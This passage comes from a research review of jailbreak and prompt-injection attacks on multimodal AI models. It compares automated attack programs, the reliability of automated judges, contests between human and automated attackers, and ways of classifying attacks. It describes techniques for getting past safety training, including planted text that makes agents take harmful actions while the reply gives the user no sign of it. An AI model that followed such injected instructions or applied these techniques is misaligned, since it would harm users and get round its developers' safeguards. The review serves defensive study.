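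The experiment shows less clearly how strong each input could be by itself. *PolyJailbreak* doesn't say whether the program searched again for the best text when it had no picture. If it simply removed the picture from a finished pair, text that relied on the picture would fail. The picture-only test kept the harmful request in plain words, which made the request easy for the target to refuse.

HACA's picture-only test had the same handicap and succeeded on 24% of 50 requests to GPT-5. Text alone succeeded on 94%, and text and pictures together on 100%. Adding pictures to the text therefore gained only three requests, a much smaller effect than pictures had for PolyJailbreak on Gemini.

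Wang and colleagues also tested inputs that the program had developed against Llama 3.2 Vision and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the other models. They report strong transfer but show the rates only in a chart. Inputs developed against Claude often worked better on other models than those developed against Llama, although the attack succeeded less often on Claude itself. An input that gets past a stricter model may depend less on one model's quirks, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

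A fixed recipe sometimes beat PolyJailbreak's learned search. FlipAttack, which applies a simple transformation to text, succeeded on 90.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 46% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 86% and 34.5% for PolyJailbreak. But PolyJailbreak was more consistent across models, since FlipAttack's success rate was below 25% on three of the open ones.

### Programs that search over human ideas

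All 30 of HACA's elements come from published research, and people devised many of the underlying tricks by hand. The planner combines the elements, and other models carry them out. HACA is an optimised attack, but much of its strength comes from this library of earlier ad hoc and scripted attacks.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the choice of combination mattered little by comparison. They replaced the planner with random selection from the library on the same 50 requests to GPT-5. The success rate fell from 100% to 94%, a difference of three requests that could be due to chance. The average number of queries rose from 1.90 to 3.24, so the planner's main benefit was reducing the number of queries.

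PolyJailbreak gives similar evidence. At the fifth step, its learned search was 10.75 to 19.25 percentage points ahead of simpler searches on difficult targets such as GPT-4.1 and Claude. But random selection from the same library also did well. Wang and colleagues credit this to the library and to how their program turns strategies into inputs.

People therefore supply the ideas, and the program applies each one to hundreds of requests and tries it in combinations that nobody would have time to test. Adding one element to a HACA group of five creates 3,125 new combinations. On GPT-5, however, the planner never used six of the 30 elements, including one based on the older FigStep attack, and it used each of seven others in fewer than 15 of the 947 attempts.

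### Whether a program can find new strategies

HACA can produce combinations that nobody has tried, but it can't add new elements to its library. PolyJailbreak also selects from a fixed library. Testing for invention requires a program that can write its own strategies.

In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) built a program that starts with a single example and has a language model write 3 to 6 attack strategies, which it arranges as a tree with broad approaches as branches. In each round, it either refines a promising strategy or adds a new one intended to differ from the existing ones, up to a total of 15. Another model analyses why attempts failed. The average success rate across 12 models was 89.5%, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

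To measure variety, Li and colleagues converted the strategies' names and prompts into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and compared the distances between them. The program's 15 strategies were 7.2% more spread out than a set taken from 15 published methods. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence of novelty, but each set's spread depends only on its own members. The figure therefore doesn't measure how far any new strategy is from the nearest published one, and 15 old ideas in unusual wording could also score well.

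The program started from one example, but it carried out its strategies with 11 image tools that people had chosen for it. The language model that wrote the strategies, Qwen2.5-72B, may also have seen descriptions of jailbreaks in its training data.

Many successful attacks in the trees distracted the target before it reached the harmful request. When Li and colleagues applied this principle to FigStep's existing pictures, the success rate rose from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is better evidence that the program had found something useful that FigStep lacked, but people noticed the pattern in its results, and distraction was already a known idea. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their puzzle attack works.

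No one has shown that any of these three systems found a strategy that was not already in its starting material, including its language models' training data. In a stronger test, experts would compare each strategy with the published literature, and the model proposing the strategies would have been trained before the relevant papers appeared.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

The main objection to these results is that a model decides whether an attack succeeded, usually without a person checking. Zhao and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The GPT-5 replies they publish as examples contain general advice on housekeeping, air filtration and tamper-evident packaging. A judge model that is shown the forbidden request can classify such a reply as help with it, but it is debatable whether the advice would help a criminal much.

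Judges agree well with people on some sets of replies. In *RedDarwin* (2026), one person agreed with a DeepSeek judge on 95 of 100 replies, and another agreed on 96. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found 94.8% agreement on 97 replies between people and Llama Guard 3, the judge used in TreeTeaming. In all five disagreements, Llama Guard wrongly counted the reply as harmful. However, both studies tested text models, and replies to pictures may be harder to judge.

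*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did check replies from image jailbreaks. One person and the judge agreed on 80% of 250 replies, a sample that deliberately included many borderline cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.594. The two figures imply that about 51% of the verdicts would have matched by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.59$$

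Using the person's verdicts instead of the judge's would have changed the estimated success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points. The study's main comparisons between kinds of picture would have come out the same way.

Automatic judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with one person's labels on 618 replies, most of them difficult. The judge flagged only 69% of the replies that the person considered harmful, and the person agreed with 85% of its flags. On these replies, automatic scoring therefore understated how often the attacks succeeded.

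Some of the judges' mistakes follow a pattern. According to *MetaBreak* (2025), one specially trained judge may rely too heavily on how a reply ends. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that GPT-4.1, also HACA's judge, and Qwen2.5-72B were reliable on openly harmful content but less reliable on some other content. GPT-4.1 agreed with people slightly less often than Qwen did, particularly on persuasive misinformation.

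Patterns in a judge's errors matter more during the attack than in the final count of successes because, as *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out, the judge also steers the attack. The paper estimates that its own judge counted 12% of failures as successes and 15% of successes as failures.

*ATTCK-R* concludes that the measured success rate should be off by about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use, the judge's error rates put the measured single-attempt success rate within 2.5 points of the true rate only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. Repeated attempts, as in Best-of-N, can make the error much larger. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of harmless replies, each independently, and the attacker made ten queries per request, the attack would appear to succeed on 72% of requests even against a target that never gave a harmful reply.

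This calculation is pessimistic because judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for compliance. Errors of this size also couldn't explain HACA's result on GPT-5, where the judge accepted 52% of attempts. With *ATTCK-R*'s error rates, the true rate would be about 55%. But nobody has measured GPT-4.1's error rates on HACA's replies, and high agreement on another study's text doesn't establish them. The reported rates would be much more convincing if a second judge, not used in the search, also scored the attempts and people checked a sample of its verdicts.

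### Use by developers

A developer can run the same loop to find weaknesses before an attacker does, collect the inputs that succeed, train the model to refuse them, and run the loop again. Judge errors are less damaging in this setting because a person can take some time to discard false successes before training. Missed successes are worse than false ones, because the developer never learns of the weakness.

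Zhao and colleagues recommend their attacks for safety testing, as do Wang and colleagues, who also notified the providers of the models they had broken. Neither paper reports that anyone repaired a model this way, so the case for using the loop to repair models rests on how it should work rather than on measured improvement.

Wang and colleagues used their attack, PolyJailbreak, to compare existing defences. ECSO, a defence designed for multimodal models, reduced the attack's average success rate from 83% to 42%. AdaShield, another such defence, reduced it to 47%. Extra safety training is another option, but HACA still succeeded on 83% of requests to VLGuard.

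Repair is also difficult because successful attacks vary widely. PolyJailbreak found at least 84 successful combinations of strategies on every model, and combinations outside each model's 15 most frequent accounted for 41% to 69% of the successes. Training a model to refuse only the common combinations would leave it vulnerable to many others. A convincing test of a repair would keep some strategies out of the training data, run the loop with them afterwards, and check how many harmless requests the repaired model refuses.

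## People and programs compared in the same tests

Much of HACA's strength came from tricks that people had already published, so its results don't show whether a program attacks better than a person with the same target. In their 2023 survey, Shayegani and colleagues argued that automated search for text attacks finds weaknesses that hand-written prompts miss. They also argued that patching one prompt at a time doesn't stop automated search, since a program can search again after every patch.

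In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team placed more emphasis on people. They wrote that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. In the team's own operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient search and sometimes better. Gradient search takes a lot of computation, usually requires full access to the model, and targets only the model. The most effective attacks on a product, however, often combine weaknesses in several of its parts.

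The team also automates some of its testing. Once it had too many products to test entirely by hand, it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that rewrites prompts, runs methods such as PAIR and TAP, and scores the replies. This allowed for covering more risks, but the team still relied on people to decide what to test, judge replies on specialised subjects such as medicine, and recognise how an answer might affect a user in distress. The disagreement with the 2023 survey is therefore smaller than it looks, because the lesson about gradients isn't an argument against PAIR or TAP, which don't use gradients.

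Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates for people and programs on the same task. Any comparison also depends on what counts as success, and according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), red teaming has no standard definition of it. A program could succeed on more requests than a person and still find fewer kinds of weakness, cost more per success, or produce attacks that look less like real ones.

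### Success rates in text-only contests

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles about attacking language models. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret string. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from a program. The data cover 30 puzzles over 400 days, up to March 2025.

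Mulla and colleagues treated each user's work on one puzzle as a case. Users worked with a program in only 347 of about 6,600 cases. They solved 69.5% of those cases, compared with 47.6% of the cases they worked on only by hand. Users solved 76.9% of the cases in which they relied on a program alone and 63.1% of those in which they combined a program with work by hand.

The programs had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so their lead can't come only from which puzzles people chose to automate. But the comparison partly measures persistence, because users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle is probably more determined than a visitor who types a few prompts and leaves, and the median user made only 18 attempts in total. The labels also depended partly on persistence. Mulla and colleagues automatically labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests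 as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for less clear cases.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. They held a contest with more than 500 participants and ran a search program on some of the same tasks. The attacker had to plant text that would make an AI agent take an unwanted action. The program kept a pool of candidate texts, had a language model rewrite the promising ones, and used another model to score the results.

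The contestants and the program had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task with a particular model and defence. For every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. The contestants did not know which model or defence they faced.

However, this comparison is between a single run of the program and the combined attempts of everyone who took part. If 100 people attempt a scenario and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, although the typical contestant fails. Nasr and colleagues expect that the program would also do considerably better with several independent runs.

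Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. On this evidence, the program performed like a good contestant but not like the best of several hundred. That is compatible with the Crucible results, which used the average user for comparison.

### Patching and adaptation

Nasr and colleagues also provide evidence on whether automation defeats patching. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search program 96%. This supports the 2023 argument, because training against known attacks did little to stop a program that could look for new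 ones.

Human contestants also got past the defences, with 265 successful attacks against one that marks trusted text with special symbols and 178 against one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The successful attackers could all change their approach after a failure, which a fixed script cannot do. Gong and colleagues had earlier adapted an image attack in the same way, cutting FigStep's image into pieces to get past GPT-4V's suspected text filter.

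The search program also succeeded more often when it was given details of the defence. Against MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, the program's success rate on one model was 76% without those details and 95% with them.

Mia and colleagues' September 2026 survey of text attacks updates the 2023 claim. Today's models resist plainly worded harmful requests much better than earlier ones, but automated and optimised attacks still get past them. The survey also lists common drawbacks of automated attacks, including the number of queries and amount of computation they need and their poor transfer to models with strong safety training.

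### People testing pictures and screens

The contests above used only text. For pictures, the evidence comes from separate tests of people and of programs.

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced testers write 363 pairs of harmful requests, with one version in text only and the other including a picture. They sent all 726 prompts to four models, and 17 other people rated the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The prompts succeeded about 62% of the time on Pixtral 12B, 39% on Qwen VL Plus, 19% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than those with pictures.

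Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same prompts to later models from the same four developers.

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |

Ford and colleagues report that the success rate rose by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 between the two Claude models. These increases are consistent with the rates published in 2025. But the follow-up also gives first-round rates for GPT-4o of only 4% for text and 7% with pictures, so the figures for the newer models are safer to rely on than the increases.

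The pictures may have added little because 211 of the 363 picture prompts kept the harmful request in the text and paired it with a harmless picture. Only 89 had text embedded in the picture, the kind of attack that Microsoft's testers found effective on a vision-language model. An average over all the prompts is therefore a poor measure of attacks that depend on the picture.

Every model received the same fixed set of prompts, so the testers also could not revise a prompt after a particular model refused it. The 27% on GPT-5 and HACA's 97.7% do not show that programs are more than three times as effective as people, because HACA could make ten queries per request, used different requests, and relied on an automated judge.

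For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, the largest test with human attackers is a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In the screen scenarios, participants wrote text for places an outsider might control, such as a sidebar or an advertisement.

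Attacks succeeded in 3.1% of attempts against screen-using agents, 4.8% against agents that call tools through text, and 2.5% against coding agents. Success rates varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time on screens and 8.9% in text-based tool use, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.1% and 0.6%. A text-only test would have understated the risk from screens for both models.

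*SIR* (2026) covers automated testing of computer-using agents, with 50 cases and newer models. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 20% of the relevant cases on Claude 4.6, and in 10% on Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Attempts to disrupt a service succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, but that category had at most four cases, so one different outcome would change the rate by at least 25 percentage points.

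These percentages aren't comparable with the contest's 3.1%, which is a share of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, 50 attempts would break about 80% of cases. The counting method alone could therefore make the human figure look lower or higher than the automated one.

A developer can test a model with both automated and human attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, covers both Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and its contest for human attackers. Gray Swan repeated that contest several times in 2026, with scenarios that include computer use. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week public contest with large prizes for prompt injections against agents in production use.

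### What carries over from text

People's lead over automated search in the text contest is a poor guide to attacks on pixels, because no person could choose 150,528 colour values by hand. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image classifiers, programs that need little computation, such as projected gradient descent, broke defences far more effectively than any person could, but they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. An attacker who has a multimodal model's weights, or its image encoder, is closer to the image-classifier case.

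Without that access, attacking a model through pictures is more like attacking it through text. Both people and language models can write a sentence on a picture, choose a scene or invent a puzzle. The text contests are most relevant to text planted in screenshots, where the attacker still has to find persuasive wording. Even there, the success rates don't carry over, as the differences between Gemini's and Claude's results show.

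The advantage of adapting to a defence should carry over to pictures and sound, since it doesn't depend on words. None of these tests included recordings, so they don't show how people compare with programs on sound. A person can change their tone or read a request in another accent, but can't make the thousands of precise variations that Hughes and colleagues' program produced.

### Variety of weaknesses

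A program rewarded only for success tends to repeat what works. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports an early example, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In one version, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Another version's questions were about as varied, and about as good at provoking offensive replies, as those of paid human testers.

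The human testers' questions and the program's had similar variety scores but differed in content. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the program's. The researchers concluded that people and programs find different failures and complement each other. The experiment used only text, and its models are now very old, but it shows why a method with a high success rate may still have tried only a narrow range of questions.

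Attacks from crowds of people can lack variety too. In the Gray Swan contest, one participant succeeded 63 times by telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, using nearly identical versions of one template. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so it was in effect a reusable script. Counting those attacks as 63 discoveries would greatly overstate the variety of weaknesses found.

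Li and colleagues report a visual diversity score of 0.641 for TreeTeaming and 0.500 for Trust-VLM, an earlier automated method. The score measures how much the test pictures differ from one another, not how many separate weaknesses they expose, and the comparison includes no human testers.

People have a clearer advantage when nobody has yet defined the weakness. An automated search needs an objective, so it can't pursue a harm that no one has specified. To test an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, generated 50 pictures per prompt, and labelled the results by hand. A program could now repeat the test at scale, but a person first had to recognise the possible harm and decide how to measure it.

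### Cost per success

People who solved a Crucible puzzle by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used a program. Mulla and colleagues say that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a factor of 7.7. They caution that people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, so programs were used on harder puzzles on average.

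The programs used more queries than people did, though it is unclear how many. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. Across 868 automated sessions, the first average would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset's total leaves about 72 per automated session.

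Nasr and colleagues found that their contestants, as a group, needed fewer queries than the search program. But the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, because a program can send one in seconds while a person may spend several minutes writing it. When the program succeeded against models with no added defence, it needed a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

The Gray Swan contest produced one success for every 31 attempts. Its $40,000 prize fund comes to about $4.60 per success, excluding the cost of running the models and the participants' mostly unpaid time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 automated tries on a text request cost $14, excluding the labour of designing the method. It will be unclear whether people or programs are cheaper until a study adds up labour and computing for both.

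### What real attackers do

Bullwinkel and colleagues base part of their advice on Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 study of phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Among 100 pages that appeared to have fooled an AI detector, attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or masking parts of a page and stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed suffixes like those from GCG.

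This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that computed ones are rare. Forums show what people choose to share, and a picture altered too faintly for anyone to notice is less likely to turn up in such a collection. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the preference for simple attacks to how easily most models can be jailbroken, so attackers might turn to methods that take more effort if developers blocked the simple ones.

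Contests also give people information and incentives that real attackers would lack, so the attacks they write aren't necessarily realistic. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation before writing an attack and told them exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to one turn. Nasr and colleagues awarded more points for shorter prompts, but real attackers generally have no reason to be brief.

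## The attack classes side by side

The table sorts the attacks by the access to the target each one needs and by how the attacker finds the input. Researchers often test black-box attacks on open models, but these attacks belong in the black-box row because they don't use the weights. Italics mark text-only attacks, and an asterisk marks an attack that also fits another cell.

| Access needed | Ad hoc | Scripted | Random search | Gradient search | Search by another AI model |
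|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | None | None | None | Carlini and colleagues' images; Qi and colleagues' universal image; Bagdasaryan and colleagues' images and sounds; self-interpreting images; Image Hijacks; UMK; Krishnan and colleagues' sound and text; HADES\*; *GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, AutoPrompt, ARCA, GBDA* | None |
| Partial | None | None | None | Jailbreak in Pieces\*; attacks on a public captioner | None |
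| Black-box | Written labels on CLIP; the labelled cat shown to LLaVA; Rehberger's picture for Bard; Microsoft's overlaid instructions; red-team prompts and contest entries | FigStep; MM-SafetyBench; GAMBIT\*; *FlipAttack* | Best-of-N; Zhao and colleagues' query attack\* | The Bard images\*; M-Attack\*; Niu and colleagues' images\*; Schaeffer and colleagues' images\*; UltraBreak\*; FORCE\*; Jailbreak Connectivity\* | Arondight; IDEATOR; HACA; PolyJailbreak; TreeTeaming; *PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo, Nasr and colleagues' search program* |

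All the gradient-search attacks in the black-box row are transfer attacks. M-Attack needs the weights of three public encoders, so it is white-box on those surrogates. It is black-box on GPT-4o, which only receives the finished picture. Jailbreak Connectivity also queries its target before computing the picture.

Zhao and colleagues' attack starts with an image computed on surrogate models and improves it with random queries. Jailbreak in Pieces has partial access to LLaVA because it uses that model's encoder, but it has only black-box access to Bing and Bard. GAMBIT is a script that calls a second AI model when its standard version fails.

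HADES falls under three columns because it combines a script, rewriting by a language model and a gradient search. Ye and colleagues class it as white-box, although they list the closed models Gemini Pro and GPT-4V among its targets. For those two models, the part of the image produced by the gradient search has to transfer from another model.

### Why eight cells are empty

All the empty cells are in rows where the attacker has access to the target model's internals. Such an attacker can compute gradients, and that is usually the best use of the access.

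Manual white-box attacks are missing almost by definition. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them where to write "dog" on a photograph of a cat. A person who wants to use the weights needs a program to calculate with them, which makes the attack a gradient search. An attack that ignores the weights would work equally well without them, so it belongs in the black-box row. Studying a model's internals can still give someone an idea for a manual attack, as it did when Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's neurons.

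An attacker who has the model's weights can also attack without a special input. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui et al., 2024) lists fine-tuning among the methods open to attackers with full access. For example, an attacker could retrain a downloaded model to call every cat a dog. This would not affect a company's own unaltered copy, so an attacker would still need a special input to deceive the company's users.

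A scripted white-box attack is possible. The 2024 attack survey by Liu and colleagues describes the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest ways to fool image classifiers. For the cat, it would be

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

where $L$ is small when the model answers "dog". The program calculates one gradient, moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ and stops. It never scores the result or tries again, so it follows a fixed recipe without searching. Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times with smaller changes, which takes more computation but usually works better. This may be why none of the attacks in the table stops after one step.

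A white-box attacker has little reason to use random search, at least for pictures, because the gradient is a better guide. Gradients are less reliable for text, so an AI model can help there. Ye and colleagues describe an attack called BAP, which computes a picture that makes the target model likely to agree to any request, while a language model rewrites the accompanying text over several rounds. BAP would partly fill the empty cell at the end of the white-box row.

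With partial access, a random search could use the target model's output probabilities. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* cites text jailbreaks that use logits, but none of the image or sound attacks in the table depends on logits.

### What each kind of attack requires

| Kind of attack | What the attacker must hold | Computation | Queries to the target | What a person would see | Reuse across requests | After the target is updated |
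|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a picture, by hand or script | An account | Almost none | One to five per request | Readable words, unless they are nearly the colour of the background | The recipe, but not the picture | May still work, and is easy to reword by hand |
| Gradient search with full access | All the target's weights | Hundreds to thousands of steps through the whole model | None during the search | Faint noise, or an obviously strange picture if there is no limit on the changes | One picture can serve many requests | Often needs recomputing |
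| Gradient search on the encoder | The target's image encoder | 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor | None during the search | An odd picture that doesn't show its hidden subject | One picture serves many questions about the same subject | Can survive a new language model, but probably not a new encoder |
| Gradient search on surrogates | Other models, preferably similar to the target | A search through one or more surrogates | Usually none during the search | Anything from faint changes to letter-like shapes | Depends on the goal | Uncertain, as transfer was uncertain to begin with |
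| Random search | An account and a way to score replies | Little, apart from scoring | Hundreds to thousands per request | Readable words in odd layouts, or faint noise | Usually a new search for each request | The attacker can search again |
| Search by another AI model | An account, a proposer, a judge and often an image generator | Running the other models | At most 10 or 15 per request in HACA and PolyJailbreak | Usually legible text and recognisable pictures | Strategies carry over, and some inputs do too | The attacker can search again |

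An attacker without access to a model's weights can make up for it by querying the model. With the weights, an attacker can run the entire search for a working image on their own computer, so the company running the model sees nothing until the finished image arrives. An attacker who lacks them has to test candidate images on the company's service, where every failed attempt leaves a record.

Reuse saves an attacker the most work when there are many requests. For 500 harmful requests, a universal picture needs 500 queries, one per request. HACA needs at most 5,000 and Best-of-N with pictures up to 3.6 million, although both stop early on requests that succeed. These totals don't measure how many requests would succeed under each attack. For a single request, a universal picture loses much of its advantage because the attacker still has to compute it.

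Visible changes to a picture matter mainly when someone other than the attacker sees it. A person jailbreaking a model through their own account doesn't need to hide strange colours. In a prompt injection, the user or a website's moderators may see the picture, so the attacker may have to make smaller changes and accept a lower success rate.

There is little evidence on how model updates affect these attacks, and much of the last column is inferred from how the attacks work. Encoder attacks still worked after a change of language model in LLaVA, while Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images lost some or all of their effect when the target's training differed. These results suggest that a computed image still works after an update if the parts of the model used to compute it stay the same.

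A fixed script can keep working on one new model and fail on another. FigStep did better on GPT-4o than on its predecessor GPT-4V, but in the HACA team's later test on GPT-5 it did slightly worse than plain requests. The tests used different questions and judges, so these results don't measure the decline precisely.

### Where published work is concentrated

Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video, 9 involve sound, and some involve both. The main surveys differ widely in the share of works at each level of access.

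| Survey | What the figures cover | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 65 works | 16 (25%) | 4 (6%) | 36 (55%) | 9 (14%) |
| Ye and colleagues | 28 entries for attacks on finished models | 14 (50%) | 7 (25%) | 7 (25%) | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 18 entries for adversarial attacks | 10 (56%) | 7 (39%) | 1 (6%) | None |

Much of the difference comes from how the surveys label attacks. All seven gray-box entries in the survey by Ye and colleagues are transfer-based, including the attack on Bard, a closed product. Jain and colleagues label that attack and two others of the seven black-box. If all seven counted as black-box, half of the 28 entries would be black-box, close to the 55% in the larger survey. The figure from Liu and colleagues is also low because their count leaves out jailbreaks such as FigStep, which they sort by technique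 instead of access.

The totals from Jain and colleagues also depend on how the team selected papers. The team searched the Semantic Scholar database for peer-reviewed work in English and excluded preprints, technical reports, blog posts and anecdotes. This removes much of the evidence on manual attacks, which people often publish informally, as Rehberger did with Bard. New attacks also enter the count late because peer review takes time. The totals therefore reflect peer-reviewed research and are a poor guide to what attackers do.

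The rules require a test on a multimodal model with a language model at its core, which excludes the original typographic attacks on CLIP. They allow attacks on training data, and 11 of the 65 works concern poisoning. Without the works in the table that appear to be the poisoning ones, there are 33 black-box, 11 white-box, 4 gray-box and 6 mixed works on finished models, and the black-box share rises from 55% to about 61%.

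Only nine works involve sound, even though Jain and colleagues ran extra searches for audio attacks. Four of the nine also involve pictures. Two of the other five date from 2017 and 2018, before multimodal language models existed, and seem not to meet the survey's own criteria. That leaves three works that attack such models through sound without pictures. The researchers take the imbalance as a sign of uneven coverage, not as evidence that sound is safer.

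The list also omits some eligible work, including Carlini and colleagues' image attack, which appeared at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS. The totals are good evidence that research has concentrated on images, but small differences between categories mean little.

### How the surveys classify attacks

The main surveys classify attacks by different criteria, so they can group the same attack with very different ones. One example is Jailbreak in Pieces, which hides a forbidden subject in a picture using only the image encoder.

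| Survey | First division | Role of access | Place of Jailbreak in Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Attack during use or during training | Divides the attacks during use | Gray-box, among attacks that combine text and pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of attack | Divides only the adversarial attacks | Jailbreak by perturbation, and also prompt injection |
| Jain and colleagues | Attacker's goal | A second axis | Integrity attack in the main discussion, safety attack in a table of goals and access |
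| *Evolving Safety Landscape* | Where in the model the attack acts | Background only | A compromised single input, and also a misalignment between inputs |

Ye and colleagues sort attacks by access, which shows that this attack doesn't need the language model's weights. But sorting this way also puts it beside the attack on Bard, which mainly caused false descriptions. Readers would have to check each entry separately to find out what harm an attack can do.

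Ye and colleagues' access labels also add little to their method labels, because every white-box entry uses perturbations, every gray-box entry uses transfer, and every black-box entry uses prompts. A reader who looks only at the black-box group will therefore miss transfer attacks on closed products.

Liu and colleagues divide attacks into adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning. These names are familiar and easy to look up, but they acknowledge defining jailbreaks by their goal and the other types by method or timing. An attack can therefore belong to two groups, as Jailbreak in Pieces does.

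Jain and colleagues sort attacks by goal to keep similar attacks together even when their inputs differ. Their scheme shows what the victim stands to lose, but it makes attacks of very different difficulty look alike. The safety group includes both universal pictures that require the target's weights and harmful questions that someone simply reads aloud. The scheme also requires judging each attack's main goal. Jailbreak in Pieces makes the model misinterpret a picture to draw out a harmful answer, which may be why it appears under both goals.

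*Evolving Safety Landscape* shows which part of a model an attack disrupts. This is useful to someone redesigning that part, but gives little information about who could carry out the attack.

In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify attacks first by kind of input, which makes gaps in research on sound and video easy to find, and then by type of attack. They use attacker access only to subdivide adversarial attacks on images. They also place Qi and colleagues' universal image among training-phase jailbreaks, although Qi and colleagues computed it on an already trained model without changing any training data.

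None of these surveys classifies attacks by degree of automation. Liu and colleagues come closest by separating jailbreaks that use perturbations from those that manipulate prompts, but this division groups attacks written by hand with those produced by a script.

### What the classes tell a defender

The access an attack needs predicts whether secrecy will help. A developer who keeps the image encoder private can stop an attack that needs that exact encoder, but not one that works through surrogates. The number of queries an attack needs predicts whether a query limit will help. Access alone doesn't predict this, since Best-of-N and HACA are both black-box attacks but need different numbers of queries. The degree of automation predicts how long a repair will last, because an attacker can rerun a search against the repaired model, but a script can't adapt to the repair.

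Neither axis fully predicts whether cleaning up a picture will work against an attack, because the size of the change also matters. Jain and colleagues describe feature squeezing, in which a program compares a model's answer to a picture with its answer to a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels. If a faint perturbation makes the model answer "dog" to a picture of a cat, the copy may bring back the answer "cat", and the disagreement reveals the attack. If someone has written "dog" in large letters across the picture, the word will probably survive in the copy and both answers will be wrong. Gradient search can produce both faint and large changes.

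Size matters even more for certified defences. Randomised smoothing, another method covered by Jain and colleagues, gives a probabilistic guarantee for a classifier $f$:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 < R$$

The guarantee applies to every change smaller than $R$, regardless of how the attacker searches or whether they have the weights. A large written word can easily exceed $R$. Researchers have extended such guarantees to image encoders, but it remains difficult to guarantee the whole process up to the written reply.

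The attacker's goal is a better predictor than access or degree of automation of which countermeasures will work after the model has processed the picture. Suppose an attacker with the target's weights computes three pictures by the same method. One makes the model call a cat a dog, one makes it answer a forbidden question, and one makes it add an appointment to the user's calendar. The three attacks belong in the same cell of the classification table because they share the same access and degree of automation, although their goals differ.

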